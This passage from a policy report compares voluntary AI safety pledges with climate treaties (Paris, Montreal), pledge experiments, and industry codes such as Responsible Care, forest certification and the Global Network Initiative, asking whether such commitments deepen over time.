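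A common price won 93 percent of countries' votes and individual commitments won 80 percent, although Hofmann and colleagues had expected the looser agreement to attract more support. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia feared that high carbon prices elsewhere would reduce demand for their fuel, so they offered their votes in return for a lower price. This often worked, and the researchers thought the other countries would probably have chosen substantially higher prices without them, so broader support may have made the agreement somewhat shallower. The organisers had also told the price committees that a border tax would accompany the carbon price. This gave countries a reason to join that the other committees lacked and may explain part of the difference in support.

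A laboratory experiment with more groups supports the main result. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, had groups of four negotiate over contributions to a shared project. When the lowest proposal became a binding minimum for all who took part, players invested 83 percent of the amount that would have been best for the group. With individual commitments, they invested 45 percent. The minimum rule worked well because a player who raised the lowest proposal raised everyone else's contribution too, and nobody had to give more than they had proposed.

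Some groups instead tried to agree on a separate contribution for each member, which resembles the arrangement Gilligan recommended. Those that succeeded committed to 87 percent of the best amount, but only 43 percent of the negotiations ended in agreement. Tailored commitments may therefore be good for cooperation but hard to negotiate.

### Whether contributions rise with repetition

New rounds of pledging did not lead to deeper pledges in the Singapore experiment. Groups pledged up to five times, and their production drifted upwards at about the same rate as in groups that made no pledges.

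Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, tested a ratchet on contributions rather than promises. They had 368 students play in fixed groups of four for five rounds, each time dividing 100 units between themselves and a common project. Under the ratchet, no player could contribute less than in the previous round. Contributions rose from 21 units in the first round to 36 in the last, whereas without the ratchet they fell from 46 to 11. But the averages over all five rounds were nearly the same, at 29 units with the ratchet and 31 without. Players started cautiously when they knew they couldn't reduce their contributions later, as they also did in an earlier experiment by Gallier and Sturm (2021), *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*.

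The rising contributions alone do not show that the ratchet worked. It might have come out ahead in a longer game, since those groups were contributing three times as much by the end, but players who expected a longer game might also have started lower.

Average contributions almost doubled, from 31 units to 59, when players could make five smaller contributions within each round instead of one. Gallier and colleagues explain that a player can then give a little, see whether others respond, and stop before losing much.

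### Why the results differ

The experiments agree more than their main results suggest, because their rules gave players different ways to respond to a weak promise. In Auckland, an accepted pledge took effect automatically, so a selfish player could avoid contributing only by pledging little, and the partner could then cancel the deal. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could promise a lot and give little, risking only a bad grade. In Singapore, fines made pledges more costly to break, but players could avoid them by making easy pledges or refusing to join. Singapore's players could also vote against weak pledges, but a rejection left everyone free to produce as much as they liked, so a player with a weak pledge had little to fear from it.

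Making pledges binding therefore helps most when a party can't choose an easy pledge without consequences. The Auckland rule prevented this by letting partners refuse, and the common minimum by tying each player's commitment to everyone else's.

Repeated play with the same people explains less of the difference in results. The Auckland students cooperated even though they changed partners every round and couldn't build a reputation with anyone. The Singapore groups stayed together and did no better than groups without pledges. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, grades were given at the end, too late to change anyone's behaviour, so they could only have had an effect if players anticipated them. Bad grades could have had more influence in a longer game, although reputation points had little effect over many rounds in Singapore.

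Players in these laboratory games could also see exactly what others had contributed, so differences in how visible cheating was can't explain the results. Poor visibility would probably make cooperation harder. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023), players knew the group's total output but had only unreliable information about individuals. They cooperated more when they could commit to punishing the whole group if it missed its target than when punishment fell on individuals. AI developers are in a similar position because they can rarely check how thoroughly a rival tested its model.

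### What students can show about companies in a race

These experiments are good evidence about the effects of rules because the researchers assigned students to different rules at random. The groups were small, which is a weakness for studying a treaty among nearly two hundred countries, but they are closer in size to the handful of frontier AI developers.

The size of the effects is much harder to generalize to companies. The Singapore participants earned about 11 Singapore dollars each and played anonymously, so a bad reputation ended with the session. A company's reputation with customers, staff and regulators lasts longer, so public criticism may influence a company more than reputation points influenced students. But a company also answers to investors, who may object if it gives up revenue for safety.

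The fixed payoffs are a bigger problem. A free rider in these games keeps their own money and shares in the benefits that others pay for, but earns nothing extra by overtaking them. An AI company that skips safety tests may release its model sooner and take customers from more careful rivals. That reward can also grow as models become more capable, while the students' payoffs followed the same formula in every round. Cooperation is therefore probably harder in a race than it was in the laboratory. The games also had no government that might legislate if the pledges failed, a possibility relevant to separate experiments on public support for regulation.

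These games also did not allow early contributions to make later ones cheaper, which Hale's argument for modest first steps requires. Repeated pledges did not deepen in Singapore, which is evidence against relying on repetition alone but weak evidence about pledges that make the next step cheaper.

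## The Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol as field tests

Governments have far more at stake than the students in the laboratory did, and they have made three rounds of pledges under the Paris Agreement since 2015. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a useful comparison because its members first agreed to a partial cut and then strengthened it repeatedly.

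### How the Paris cycle works

The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. The treaty sets no minimum pledge and no formula for dividing the work among parties.

Parties to the Paris Agreement must submit a new pledge every five years. Under Article 4, each pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". Most parties also report on their emissions and progress every two years, and technical experts review the reports. Every five years, the parties compare their combined effort with the temperature goals in a global stocktake, which doesn't grade individual countries. The first ended in 2023, so governments could use its results in the pledges due in 2025.

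Most of the legal duties in the Paris Agreement concern procedure. The drafters used "shall" for submitting a pledge, reporting on it and pursuing domestic measures with the aim of achieving it. No article obliges a party to reach its target. The drafters wrote that each successive pledge "will" go beyond the last, and many lawyers read "will" as a strong expectation rather than a duty. The International Court of Justice concluded in a July 2025 advisory opinion that successive pledges must become more demanding, but such opinions don't bind governments.

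A committee of twelve experts oversees compliance with the Paris Agreement, and the treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". If a party fails to submit a pledge or a required report, the committee can open a case, help the party draw up a plan and publish its findings. It can't rule that a pledge is too weak, so the treaty gives nobody the power to enforce its expectation that each pledge go further than the last.

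### Three rounds of pledges

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) tracks the pledges in an annual report with two main measures. One is how much the world would warm this century if governments kept their pledges and then continued with similar efforts. The other is the emissions gap, the difference in a given year between emissions under the pledges and emissions on a path that would meet a temperature goal.

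Projected warming and the 2030 emissions gap give different impressions of the decade after the Paris Agreement. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) puts projected warming at 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement and 2.3–2.5°C a decade later. But in 2015 UNEP expected 2030 emissions to exceed a 2°C path by 12 to 14 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and by 2025 that gap had narrowed only to between 10 and 12 billion. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, reported that the American withdrawal would add another 2 billion.

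| Round of pledges | Projected warming if governments keep them | Gap in 2030 to a 2°C path (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3–3.5°C | 12–14 |
| 2020–21 | 2.6–2.7°C | 11–13 |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 10–12 |
| 2025, after the US withdrawal | 2.6°C | 12–14 |

Where the table gives a range, the lower figure generally assumes that poorer countries get the outside support that part of their pledges depends on. Small differences mean little because UNEP has revised its data and methods. Projections to 2100 also depend heavily on assumptions about the decades after the pledges end. The 2030 gap, which doesn't require those assumptions, suggests that later rounds of pledges did little to deepen the targets for that year.

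The newest pledges mainly concern 2035, where they made more difference. According to Carbon Brief, the gap to a 2°C path in that year was 6 billion tonnes smaller in UNEP's 2025 report than in the previous one. The pledges still had only a slight effect on projected warming, which fell by 0.3°C between the two reports. A third of that fall came from changes in method, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another third.

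The 2026 edition projects warming of 2.6°C, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The projection is higher partly because the United States has left and partly because UNEP revised its estimates of past emissions. Pledges that arrived after the 2025 edition made a negligible difference, according to the Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026). If governments carried out all their pledges, emissions would fall by 11–15 percent between 2025 and 2035. Limiting overshoot of 1.5°C to the lowest level UNEP still considers possible would require a 45 percent cut, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

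UNEP also changed its benchmark in 2026, which makes the newest gap look smaller. Its old 1.5°C path assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020. Because they hadn't, the new path starts in 2025 and lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, gives a 2035 gap of 16 billion tonnes to the new path. The gap to the old path would have been 25 billion. The difference of 9 billion tonnes reflects years of delay, not new government pledges.

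The UN's climate secretariat measures cuts from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025. Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that, by the secretariat's own count, the pledges would cut emissions 6 percent by 2035, or 9 percent with their conditional parts. The UN had estimated 10 percent a year earlier, but that figure relied on guesses for many missing pledges and still included the American one.

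### Late, weakened and abandoned pledges

About 95 percent of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for the third round of pledges. By the end of September 2025, only 60 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035, though they accounted for 63 percent of global emissions. Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) reports that 127 pledges had been submitted on behalf of 154 parties by the end of August 2026, since the European Union submits one for all its members. The remaining parties, about 40 of them, were then eighteen months late.

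The pledges that did arrive were often more thorough. Brown, Cassel and Binetti (2026), in *Achieving Climate Cooperation in a Fragmented World*, found that they covered more of the economy, used better modelling and explained more clearly how governments would carry them out. They still fell well short of what the temperature goals require. Repeated rounds of pledging can evidently make pledges more thorough without making them much more ambitious.

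Some governments weakened their pledges in ways that the headline percentages did not show. In the second round, Brazil again pledged to cut emissions by 43 percent from their 2005 level by 2030, but it raised its estimate of the 2005 level from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. This increased the emissions allowed in 2030 from roughly 1.2 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Brazil restored its original level of effort in 2023. Mexico also revised its baseline, so its second pledge allowed higher emissions than its first.

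In the third round, no member of the G20 group of large economies strengthened its 2030 target. Only thirteen countries updated theirs, and together they produce less than 1 percent of global emissions. Tandon and Keating reported that Russia and Turkey were on course to cut emissions faster than they had pledged, while Britain and Canada were likely to miss their targets. A ranking by compliance would therefore put Russia and Turkey above Britain and Canada, although the Russian and Turkish pledges had no depth.

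The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first withdrawal took effect in November 2020 and lasted until February 2021, when the Biden administration rejoined. The second took effect in January 2026. It ended a pledge to cut emissions by at least 61 percent from their 2005 level by 2035, at a time when they had fallen by 17 percent, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025).

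Leaving the treaty and changing domestic policy are separate decisions, and the policy changes did most of the direct damage. Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026) reports that UNEP now expects American emissions in 2030 to be almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than under the previous administration's policies. The treaty had no penalty that might have deterred the change. But the withdrawal didn't cause a general exodus, and Brown and colleagues judge that a critical mass of countries remains committed.

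The withdrawal also made the world's compliance look better. The gap between governments' pledges and what their policies will deliver narrowed in the 2026 report, mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge. According to the Mail & Guardian, there was otherwise little overall progress in matching policies to pledges. Average compliance rises when a party far behind its pledge withdraws it, even if no one cuts emissions.

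### Did the pledges or cheaper technology do the work?

UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a "pivotal" role in lowering projected warming. Policies in force in 2015 would have led to just under 4°C of warming, compared with 2.8°C under today's policies. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year afterwards. According to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026), UNEP also reviewed more than 220 climate policies for its 2026 report and found that many had cut emissions. On this view, the pledges gave governments a target and a date, which supporters of climate policy could use to get laws passed.

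Sceptics of the Paris Agreement's effect can point to the falling price of solar panels. Since 2015, solar capacity has grown seven times faster than forecasters expected, and renewable capacity as a whole three times faster. UNEP projected in 2025 that China's emissions would peak that year because renewable electricity was growing faster than demand for power. Governments and companies have reason to buy cheap electricity with or without a climate pledge, and Brown and colleagues think markets and economic policy increasingly drive the transition. If so, emissions would have slowed without Paris, and the pledges partly reflected a change that was already happening.

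Part of this dispute comes from mistaking evidence that climate policies work for evidence that the Paris pledge cycle caused them. Policy helped make solar power cheap, notably through German subsidies and Chinese industrial support, but much of that policy came before Paris.

UNEP estimated in 2015 that keeping the pledges would lead to 0.5–1°C less warming than the policies then in force. In its 2026 edition, the difference is only 0.2°C. The comparison is rough because the methods have changed, and removing the American pledge explains some of the decline. Even so, policies have narrowed the gap faster than new pledges have widened it.

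Two explanations fit that pattern. The first pledges may have pushed governments into adopting policies, which would be a success for Paris. Or cheaper technology may have made the old targets easy, and governments chose not to promise much more. Either way, the latest pledges add less to existing policy than the first ones did, so there is little sign that repeated rounds have deepened the commitments. The evidence is more favorable to the agreement's first round than to the idea that later rounds would keep raising ambition.

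### How the Montreal Protocol deepened

The Montreal Protocol is an example of sustained deepening. It mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The dates below apply to industrialised countries.

| Year and meeting | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Halve the use of five CFCs by the late 1990s and freeze three halons |
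| 1990, London | End CFCs and halons by 2000, and add two other chemicals, including a common solvent |
| 1992, Copenhagen | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, and add HCFCs, a temporary substitute for CFCs |
| 2007, Montreal | Bring forward the final phase-out of HCFCs, by ten years in developing countries |
| 2016, Kigali | Cut HFCs, which replaced the earlier chemicals and don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate |

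The first version of the Montreal Protocol was partial but not shallow, because CFC use was growing in the mid-1980s and producers could not halve it without finding substitutes. The parties have since eliminated almost all the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls.

The treaty has two procedures for strengthening its controls. To add a new chemical, the parties pass an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To tighten the limits on a chemical already listed, they can use an adjustment, which binds every party about six months later without ratification. The parties first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, provided it includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries, so a single reluctant government can't block a tighter limit. The parties have never needed to vote on an adjustment, though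 knowing that they could may have made consensus easier.

Expert panels tell the parties when to use these procedures. At least every four years, they assess the state of the ozone layer, its effects on health and the environment, and the technical options for replacing each chemical. Engineers from industry take part in the technical work, so negotiators learn which uses already have a substitute. The Paris stocktake relies on a less dependable timetable. According to the National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*, the UN's climate science panel might not publish its next report in time for the 2028 stocktake.

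The Montreal Protocol's trade measures made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, then stop exporting to them, and later restrict products such as refrigerators that contained the chemicals. Each new member took another market away from those still outside. These rules reduced the gain from free-riding that keeps agreements small in Harstad's model, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

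Poorer countries also had positive reasons to join. They got an extra ten years to meet most limits, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China and India had refused to join without financial help, and they joined soon after the parties agreed on the fund. The fund has since provided several billion dollars. Some Paris pledges also depend on outside money, but no fund covers their full extra cost.

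Substitutes made all of this easier, which raises the same question as with Paris about how much the treaty itself caused. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that governments would have made most of the cuts of the late 1980s anyway, for their own benefit. American officials had calculated that the United States would gain far more from avoided skin cancers than it would spend on replacing CFCs. By this argument, the early treaty was shallower than its text suggests.

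The history of CFC substitutes suggests that regulation played a larger role. DuPont, the world's biggest CFC producer, stopped most of its research on alternatives around 1980, when it thought new limits were unlikely. It resumed in 1986 as negotiations advanced, and in March 1988, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over populated regions, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The prospect of a binding limit created a market for substitutes, and once those existed, producers had a commercial reason to support stricter limits on the old chemicals. This is the kind of first step that Hale and Pahle and colleagues had in mind, one that makes the next step easier.

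The parties could also detect some cheating without anyone's cooperation. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2013, although countries reported almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and global emissions soon fell again.

CFCs were nevertheless an easier problem than fossil fuels. A few companies made most of the CFCs, which accounted for only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. Fossil fuels are used throughout the economy, and some governments depend on them for much of their income. It would be unfair to attribute the whole difference between the treaties' records to their design.

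### Which of these features AI pledges share

AI pledges resemble Paris more than Montreal, but they lack even some of the weak discipline of Paris.

| Feature | Paris Agreement | Montreal Protocol | AI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | Each government | The parties together | Each company for its own framework; governments and companies for joint pledges |
| Schedule for revision | Every five years | Expert assessments at least every four years | None that all developers share |
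| Direction of change | Upward in the text, without enforcement | Binding adjustments tighten limits | A developer can strengthen or weaken its own framework |
| Common measure | Tonnes of greenhouse gases | Tonnes of each chemical, weighted by harm | None |
| Cost of staying out | Embarrassment | Lost trade | Embarrassment |
| Help for reluctant parties | Partial climate finance | A fund for the extra cost | None |

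A shared schedule would be the easiest feature to add, though the Paris Agreement's five-year cycle is far too long for technology that changes this quickly. A schedule would let outsiders see who was late and compare each framework with the one before. Paris suggests that it would mostly improve the documents, because the parties have had a schedule, a progression clause and public reporting for a decade, and their 2030 targets have barely moved.

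AI also has scientific assessments, including the international reports on AI safety that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led since 2024. But it has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's meeting of the parties, which can turn a new finding into a tighter limit for everyone. Each AI developer can draw whatever conclusion suits it from the same evidence.

Compliance is harder to measure for AI than for ozone-depleting chemicals. Scientists could find a banned chemical in the air thousands of kilometres from the factory that emitted it. Outsiders can test an AI model once a company releases it, but they can't detect from a distance that a company skipped a test or weakened a safeguard on a model it uses internally.

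AI also has nothing comparable to the Montreal trade measures. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips based on the buyer's country rather than on whether the buyer has made or kept a safety pledge. A developer that refuses to sign a pledge can still buy chips and sell to the same customers.

AI resembles CFCs more than fossil fuels in that negotiators would need to persuade only a handful of companies. But DuPont could give up a minor product and sell its customers a replacement, whereas a frontier developer that delays a model for safety reasons gives up part of its main business and often has nothing equivalent to sell. The closest counterpart to a CFC substitute would be a safeguard that lets the developer release a useful model without much delay. Developers would accept strict pledges more readily where such safeguards existed.

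## What happened to voluntary codes in chemicals, forestry and internet rights

Companies wrote voluntary codes decades before the first AI pledges. Three cases have lasted long enough to be useful here: Responsible Care in the chemical industry, the rival schemes that certify well-managed forests, and the Global Network Initiative, in which internet companies promise to resist government censorship and surveillance. All three became stricter in some respects, but it is much harder to show that their members behaved better as a result.

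### Responsible Care without outside audits

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The following year, the company had another leak at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one company could hurt others that had been more careful. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

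Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. The association hoped to improve the industry's reputation and expected stricter regulation if it did nothing.

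The code demanded little that an outsider could check. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the results to the association, which had never expelled anyone for falling short. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could punish one another.

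### Members' pollution and accidents

King and Lenox could test the code because a federal law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not they belonged to the association. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

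The firms that joined the code were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than the rest. They also polluted more than similar firms. From 1990 onwards, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.4. This difference was small but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They concluded that the code hadn't made members improve faster, and were more cautious about whether it had made them worse.

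Another of their results is more favourable to Responsible Care. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After the code began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the code may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the code's effect, because it led non-members to improve too.

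Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's main concern in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* is that firms chose whether to join the code. A firm that finds pollution hard to reduce may join for the good publicity, and its poor record would then make the code look harmful. They also distrusted some of the production data behind the earlier study. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might report 8 or 80.

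They dealt with selection partly by looking at other plants owned by the same company. Suppose local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and membership also covers its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey can therefore bring the Louisiana plant into the code without directly changing its pollution, which helps separate the effect of the code from the reasons for joining. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

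An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The version they published in 2013 used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the code. Plants were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year on average, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of progress. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, it is safer to conclude only that membership didn't reduce pollution.

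The same two researchers reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Even at the lower figure, they valued the avoided losses at $180 million a year.

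One possible reason the same code reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company might therefore use the association's advice on preventing accidents without anyone forcing it to. This would suggest that a voluntary AI code works better against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its models, than against harms that fall mainly on others.

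### Third-party certification and its results

Responsible Care tightened slowly. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the changes in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. In 1996, the association added a voluntary peer review, which checked whether a company had suitable management systems but not how much it polluted. In 2002, it announced that independent auditors would have to certify those systems. Certification began in 2005. Every member had to complete it by the end of 2007 and must renew it every three years.

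One reason for the overhaul was that the law had come to require most of what the code did. Laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the activities that Responsible Care required in 1988, and 75 percent by 2002. Members could comply fully with the original code while doing little beyond what the law required, and some had begun to distance themselves from the programme because it no longer helped them stand out. In this report's terms, the code had lost most of its depth because the baseline had risen, and the association responded by asking more of its members.

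Critics also contributed. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already described the code's collective action problems. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says the American industry at first resisted his findings with Lenox, then replaced the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a system for disciplining members. He adds that a federal report credited their research with a direct role in these changes. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the same research by pointing to its new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The security programme followed the attacks of September 2001, which made chemical plants look like targets.

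King and Lenox had hoped that certification would be the remedy, but the later evidence is disappointing. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and detected no effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach on 1,136 facilities and found no significant change in the probability or severity of accidents. King is more positive, citing his own 2005 research, which found that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced their toxic waste.

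The results may be disappointing because of what the auditors examine. They certify that a company has procedures for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems, so a company with modest goals can pass. An AI developer could similarly pass an audit of whether it followed a safety framework that promised little testing. The revised rules did add some outside pressure. According to Quality Digest in 2006, members had to report their performance for publication on the association's website.

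Responsible Care has kept its audits since then. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 member facilities that undergo them and reports a 6 percent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. BIC Magazine's *Responsible Care companies deliver third consecutive year of record low employee safety* repeats the association's announcement of a third record year for worker safety. Neither figure is compared with results for non-members, so they don't show whether the code caused the improvement. In February 2026, the American Chemistry Council (2026) announced that its Canadian counterpart, whose industry had invented Responsible Care, would make the American certification model the only route for its own members.

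### Two forestry codes that grew stricter in different ways

Environmental groups turned to forest certification after governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007, *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*). The following year, a coalition that included the World Wide Fund for Nature, timber traders and indigenous organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Its members vote in three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests, and each chamber has a third of the votes, so timber companies can't write the rules alone, as chemical companies could.

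The FSC required independent audits from the beginning. Forest owners who pass can sell wood with the FSC label, and their reward comes from buyers who prefer it. Cashore's *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets* describes this as private regulation through the market instead of the state. Few shoppers ask where their wood comes from, so campaigners focused on large retailers. After the Rainforest Action Network organised protests, Home Depot announced in 1999 that it would give preference to certified wood, and its competitor Lowe's soon made a similar promise.

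The American forest industry responded with its own code, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the American Forest & Paper Association launched in the mid-1990s and required its members to join. Companies initially reported on their own compliance. The SFI introduced optional outside audits in 1998, later required them for certification, and eventually became independent of the trade association. European forest owners, many of whom found the FSC's rules too costly for small holdings, started another scheme in 1999. It grew into the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, which recognises national schemes, including the SFI, and now covers more forest than the FSC.

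Researchers disagreed about whether this competition raised standards or lowered them. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, traced much of the dispute to different ideas of what it means for a rule to be strict. They separated three:

| Kind of stringency | What it measures | An invented example of an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which issues the rules address | A code that ignored clearcuts now has a rule about them |
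| Prescriptiveness | How far the rules tell a company what it must do | "Consider limiting clearcuts" becomes "keep clearcuts below a stated size" |
| Performance level | How demanding the threshold is | The limit falls from 120 acres to 40 |

A code can become stricter without requiring every company to change its practices. In the invented example, a company that never clears more than 30 acres wouldn't have to change anything after any of the three revisions. The effect of a limit also depends on how it is measured. The SFI has long limited the average clearcut to 120 acres, so a company can make a much larger one if it also makes enough small ones.

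Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the American rules of the FSC and the SFI on 48 environmental and social issues, such as clearcut size and logging near streams. Together, the two programmes covered about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland. Both sets of rules became more prescriptive over time, but the increase was larger for the FSC, so the SFI did not catch up. Judge-Lord and colleagues called this pattern "upwardly divergent".

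They also considered what the new requirements would cost. The rules that the FSC added were more likely to impose costs on companies, while many of the SFI's additions may even have benefited them. Cost is close to a measure of depth, because a company has little reason to avoid a practice that pays for itself. On that reading, the industry's code grew longer and more specific, but many of the additions may have required little that companies wouldn't have done anyway. The comparison covers only the rules, so it can't establish how much logging changed under either scheme.

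Even the FSC's record is mixed. Its rules originally excluded most plantations on land that companies had cleared of natural forest after November 1994. In 2022, its members voted to move that date to the end of 2020, on condition that companies repair or compensate for the earlier damage. Supporters saw the change as a way to get forests restored, while critics thought it forgave the companies that had cleared them. Under Zhu's rule for AI frameworks, this mixed change would count as a weakening. The FSC has also lost some of the activists whose support distinguished it from its rivals. Greenpeace International, a founding member, let its membership lapse in 2018 because it thought certification was failing to protect forests in high-risk regions.

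Governments have become more involved. Meidinger (2006), in *The Administrative Law of Global Private-Public Regulation*, observed that forest certification was voluntary in name but increasingly mandatory in practice, and was gradually linking up with government programmes. The United States banned trade in illegally harvested wood in 2008, and the European Union followed with a similar law in 2010. In 2023, the EU adopted a stricter law against products from recently deforested land but has repeatedly postponed its start. Under that law, companies may use certification as evidence but remain responsible for their own checks.

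### The Global Network Initiative

The internet code also followed a scandal. Yahoo had given Chinese authorities information about the email account of the journalist Shi Tao, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Microsoft removed a Chinese critic's blog, and Google opened a censored search engine in China. Members of Congress questioned the companies at a hearing in February 2006, and one member introduced a bill to restrict such cooperation with foreign governments, but it never became law.

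Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched the Global Network Initiative in October 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. The companies promised to consider the risks to users before entering a market, to interpret government demands narrowly and to let outsiders assess how they kept these promises. They didn't promise to disobey local law. Amnesty International took part in the negotiations but declined to join because it considered the result too weak.

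The initiative did not publish its first full results for the three founders until January 2014, more than five years after the launch. It found all of them compliant. Each company chose and paid an assessor from an approved list, and the initiative's board, which includes companies as well as other members, made the final decision. The assessors couldn't examine secret American surveillance orders because the law prevented companies from disclosing them. This was a serious gap, since Edward Snowden's leaks had shown in 2013 that such orders reached the users of all three founding companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned that October because it no longer believed the companies were free to speak honestly about the subject.

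By the second round, which ended in 2016, the board had replaced its finding of compliance with a test of whether a company was making good-faith efforts to carry out the principles, with improvement over time. The requirement to improve resembles the progression clause of the Paris Agreement, and it could have pushed companies to keep improving if the board had failed those that stood still. But good faith is easier to show than compliance, and all five companies passed. So did all eleven in the next round, which the initiative reported in 2020. Outsiders can't tell whether every company earned its pass or the board was reluctant to fail anyone. New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights left in 2016, partly because it wanted clearer standards and more rigorous evaluation.

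Few companies followed the three founders into the Global Network Initiative until Facebook joined in 2013. That year, several telephone companies and equipment makers set up a separate group with its own principles and no comparable system of joint assessment. Seven of them, including Vodafone, Orange and Telefónica, joined the Global Network Initiative in 2017 and accepted its assessments. For these companies, the weaker code was a first step to the stronger one. The initiative's terms were already in place when they joined, so it grew without visibly lowering its requirements.

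Ranking Digital Rights was founded by Rebecca MacKinnon, who had also helped start the Global Network Initiative. It has provided an outside check since 2015 by scoring companies on what they disclose about their privacy and free expression policies, whether or not they have signed a voluntary code.

| Edition | Companies scored | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16 | Google, 65% |
| 2017 | 22 | Google, 65% |
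| 2018 | 22 | Google, 63% |
| 2019 | 24 | Microsoft, 62% |
| 2020 | 26 | Twitter, 53% |
| 2022 | 14 (platforms only) | Twitter, 56% |

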